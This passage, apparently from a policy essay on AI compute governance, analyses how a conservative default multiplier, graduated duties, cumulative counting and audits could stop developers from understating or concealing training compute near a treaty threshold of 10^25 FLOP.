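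A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 might instead give a low estimate. Without a conservative default, it could assume its chips were a little less busy than they were and declare 9.5 × 10^24. With the default, reviewers who had no other evidence would multiply that declaration by 1.37 and get 1.30 × 10^25. To stay below the threshold, the developer would have to understate its compute by about a third instead of a tenth, which would be easier to notice. It might also try to pass off incomplete logs as verified ones, so somebody has to check the logs.

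Finally, a developer could conceal the run. The default works by multiplying the reviewers' estimate, so it has no effect on a run that nobody declares or discovers. It can also make concealment more tempting by removing the easier option of declaring a slightly low figure. The treaty would need a separate penalty for undeclared runs, much larger than the cost of the duties.

Finding hidden computing power is the weakest part of the proposed agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as thresholds fall, because smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings. They cite Epoch AI, which has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Most of the rest may be in ordinary commercial use, but nobody can rely on that. Lifland (2026) similarly argues in *Verified Compute Allocation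 Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get around limits on AI research by using computing power that nobody effectively monitors.

### Caps and duties

Whether a smaller run is a problem depends on what the threshold is for. If the treaty bans training above 10^25 FLOP, a developer that cuts its run from 1.05 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 has complied, and a cluster of genuine runs just below the cap suggests the cap is working. Under such a ban, only false reports are a problem, and inspectors need logs to identify them.

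If the threshold triggers safety tests and incident reports, the same cut lets the developer avoid them, even though the smaller model may be almost as dangerous. Both honest and dishonest bunching then leave the regulator with less information about models it wanted to examine.

A cap also makes a conservative default harder to justify. If a developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and lost its logs, the default would make it run some tests it could have avoided under a duties threshold, but would make its lawful run look like a breach under a cap. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a breach can lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, to military action against data centres. Countries are unlikely to accept those consequences because of a deliberately high estimate. German courts similarly do not let tax officials use an estimate as a punishment.

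A safer rule for a cap would use the default only to trigger an inspection, or to pause a run that was still going. Heim and Koessler recommend something similar for thresholds in general. They would use compute as an initial filter to identify which models need a closer look, and rely mostly on better evidence, such as tests of the model, to decide which safety measures it needs. But a mild consequence gives developers less reason to keep good logs, because no developer would spend $1 million to avoid an inspection that costs $200,000.

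### Where the cluster would move

Reviewers could multiply every declaration by 1.37, or only those without adequate logs. The table shows how each rule would treat a declaration of 9 × 10^24.

| Rule | With verified logs | Without them | Where developers have a reason to bunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No factor | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | Just below 10^25 |
| Factor on every declaration | 1.23 × 10^25 | 1.23 × 10^25 | Just below 7.3 × 10^24 |
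| Factor only without logs | 9 × 10^24 | 1.23 × 10^25 | Just below 10^25 with logs, just below 7.3 × 10^24 without |

If the factor applies to every declaration, it just lowers the threshold to 7.3 × 10^24, and the cluster moves down to the new threshold. The default is then no longer a penalty default, because developers can't escape it by supplying better data and so gain nothing by keeping logs.

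If the factor applies only to undocumented figures, the reported figures may form two clusters. Developers with logs could still plan their runs to finish just below 10^25, and their logs would show that they had. The cluster below 7.3 × 10^24 would contain developers that preferred a smaller run or a lower estimate to keeping logs. Reviewers would know to look there for understated figures, and with so few models, they could examine each one.

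### Reducing the reward for staying just below

A treaty could replace the single threshold with duties that rise gradually with training compute. Suppose the cost of the duties rose steadily from nothing at 5 × 10^24 FLOP to $5 million at 1.5 × 10^25. Cutting a run from 1.05 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 would then save only $300,000, compared with $5 million under a single threshold.

Gradual duties would also widen the range of training compute over which the default gives developers a reason to prove their figures. With a factor of 1.37 and logs that cost $1 million, every developer between about 5.4 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 would gain from doing so, including some above 10^25. The disadvantage is that more developers would have some duties, and some duties are hard to divide. Developers can run more safety tests on larger models, but incident reporting is hard to scale in this way.

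Reviewers could also vary the factor with the quality of the records, as the American rules for power plants do. For example, reviewers might use 1.06 for a short gap in the logs, 1.37 for a long one and 2 when there are no logs. Each step would create a smaller notch, and developers would have a reason to keep their records just good enough to get the lower factor.

A simpler version would apply the factor only to the missing part of a run. Suppose a developer used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and has logs for 90 percent of it. The missing tenth would count as 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 9.6 × 10^23, and the total would be just below 10^25. If a fifth of the logs were missing, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25. The developer would therefore have a good reason to close the larger gap but would not suffer for the smaller one.

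Declaring a run before training would help developers have the logs ready. A developer that learns about the default only after a run may be unable to reconstruct what its chips did, like the well owner with no meter. But a declaration made in advance is a forecast, and forecasts are easy to adjust, as the Colombian contracts show. Scher and colleagues' draft deals with this by letting the technical body monitor the run, ask for copies of the model and approve changes to the training procedure. A lighter rule could require the developer to stop and ask permission when it reached the amount of compute it had declared. Either approach would cause delays and reveal a company's plans before it had announced a product.

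Cumulative counting addresses runs that stay below the threshold only because the developer did part of the work separately. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend that the United States count later fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. For models that learn from an existing model, they recommend allowing for a compute saving of up to about tenfold. If regulators applied the full factor, a model trained this way with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

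Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent, and that measuring again after every change is impractical, especially when other companies make the changes. Their objection is strong for small adjustments but weaker when a developer does a large share of its training in a second stage. The 15 percent rule is a reasonable compromise, although it creates a small notch of its own. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuned with 1.3 × 10^24 would count as 9 × 10^24, while slightly more fine-tuning would raise the count above 10^25.

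The tenfold factor is harder to accept as a default. It is much larger than any Kyoto factor, and Pistillo and Villalobos say that current estimates of the savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. The tenfold default would make sense only if developers could replace it by showing how much compute they actually saved.

All these remedies depend on audits. Dean and Larsen argue that robust auditing could limit the error in a company's published compute shares to about 6 percent, even if the company were trying to cheat. They think their basic method of logging and classification would need extra measures to achieve this. If a 6 percent error also applied to a single run, the true figure could be slightly above 10^25 when the verified figure was 9.7 × 10^24. As with revenue thresholds, auditors could keep secret how close to the threshold a declaration must be before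 they check it.

The technology for such audits is immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the methods best suited to verifying a treaty still need research or are speculative, while those available now have limited use for treaties. Until logs can be verified, a harsh factor would mainly raise the burden, like the European mark-up during the shortage of verifiers. A treaty could start with a low factor and raise it as verification improved, but developers would have less reason to invest in logging during the first years.

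### Trade secrets and small developers

A developer may accept the default because its logs would reveal too much. In the earlier example, a developer at 8 × 10^24 FLOP gained a net $4 million by providing verified logs. If it expected to lose more than that from rivals learning how it trains its models, it would withhold the logs and carry out the duties. This holds only if the duties reveal less than the logs do. If both require the developer to show inspectors its code, it has no reason to withhold the logs.

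Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body can inspect all the training code and data, and it shares what it learns about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments. The draft includes some safeguards, such as a ban on inspectors taking away data or storage devices. But companies in either country may still be reluctant to let inspectors from the other see their methods.

A default for training compute needs much less information. Reviewers need to know how many chips ran, for how long and how hard, and which training run used them. Heim and Koessler point out that companies that rent out computing power could verify how much a developer used without disclosing the developer's proprietary details. This would make disclosure less burdensome, although a company that owns its chips would need another independent source of verification.

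The cost of verification matters more at lower thresholds. A developer whose training run uses close to 10^25 FLOP and costs about $14 million can probably afford proper logs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips could reach their monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost less than $6,000, so even a simple audit could cost more than the training.

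A treaty with such a low threshold could accept standard records from a cloud provider instead of a full audit. It could also exempt types of model that pose little risk. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Each exemption reduces the burden on small developers, but gives others a reason to describe their work as exempt.

### When the state answers for a company's data

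Under a treaty, the default would apply to the government, but the company would hold the logs. The company would have no reason to spend $1 million to avoid a high estimate by reviewers if that estimate had no consequences for it. The government would have to pass on the consequences, for example through a national law that used the same default to decide which duties applied to the company. It could also require companies of any size to keep logs, in which case the legal duty, more than the default, would lead them to do so.

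Some governments may prefer not to know how much compute a training run used. A government that wants its leading developer to stay ahead, and suspects that a run exceeded the threshold, has little reason to demand accurate logs as long as the reviewers' estimate is low. The default then gives both the government and the company a reason to stay silent. A duty to report, with a penalty if other evidence later showed that the government had withheld what it knew, would address this better than a higher factor.

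The reviewers could also be biased. Kyoto reviewers had a ranked list of estimation methods, and the countries they reviewed were not usually military rivals. American and Chinese officials estimating each other's training compute might choose assumptions that gave a high figure, and then multiply it by 1.37. If the estimate was 30 percent too high before that multiplication, a developer that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP would get a default of 1.07 × 10^25.

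*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether countries can tell if others are complying. For both sides to trust the default, a treaty would have to fix the estimation method in advance, including how much of the chips' capacity reviewers should assume was used. Governments could then calculate their own default before a training run began and decide whether to make the developer keep better logs.
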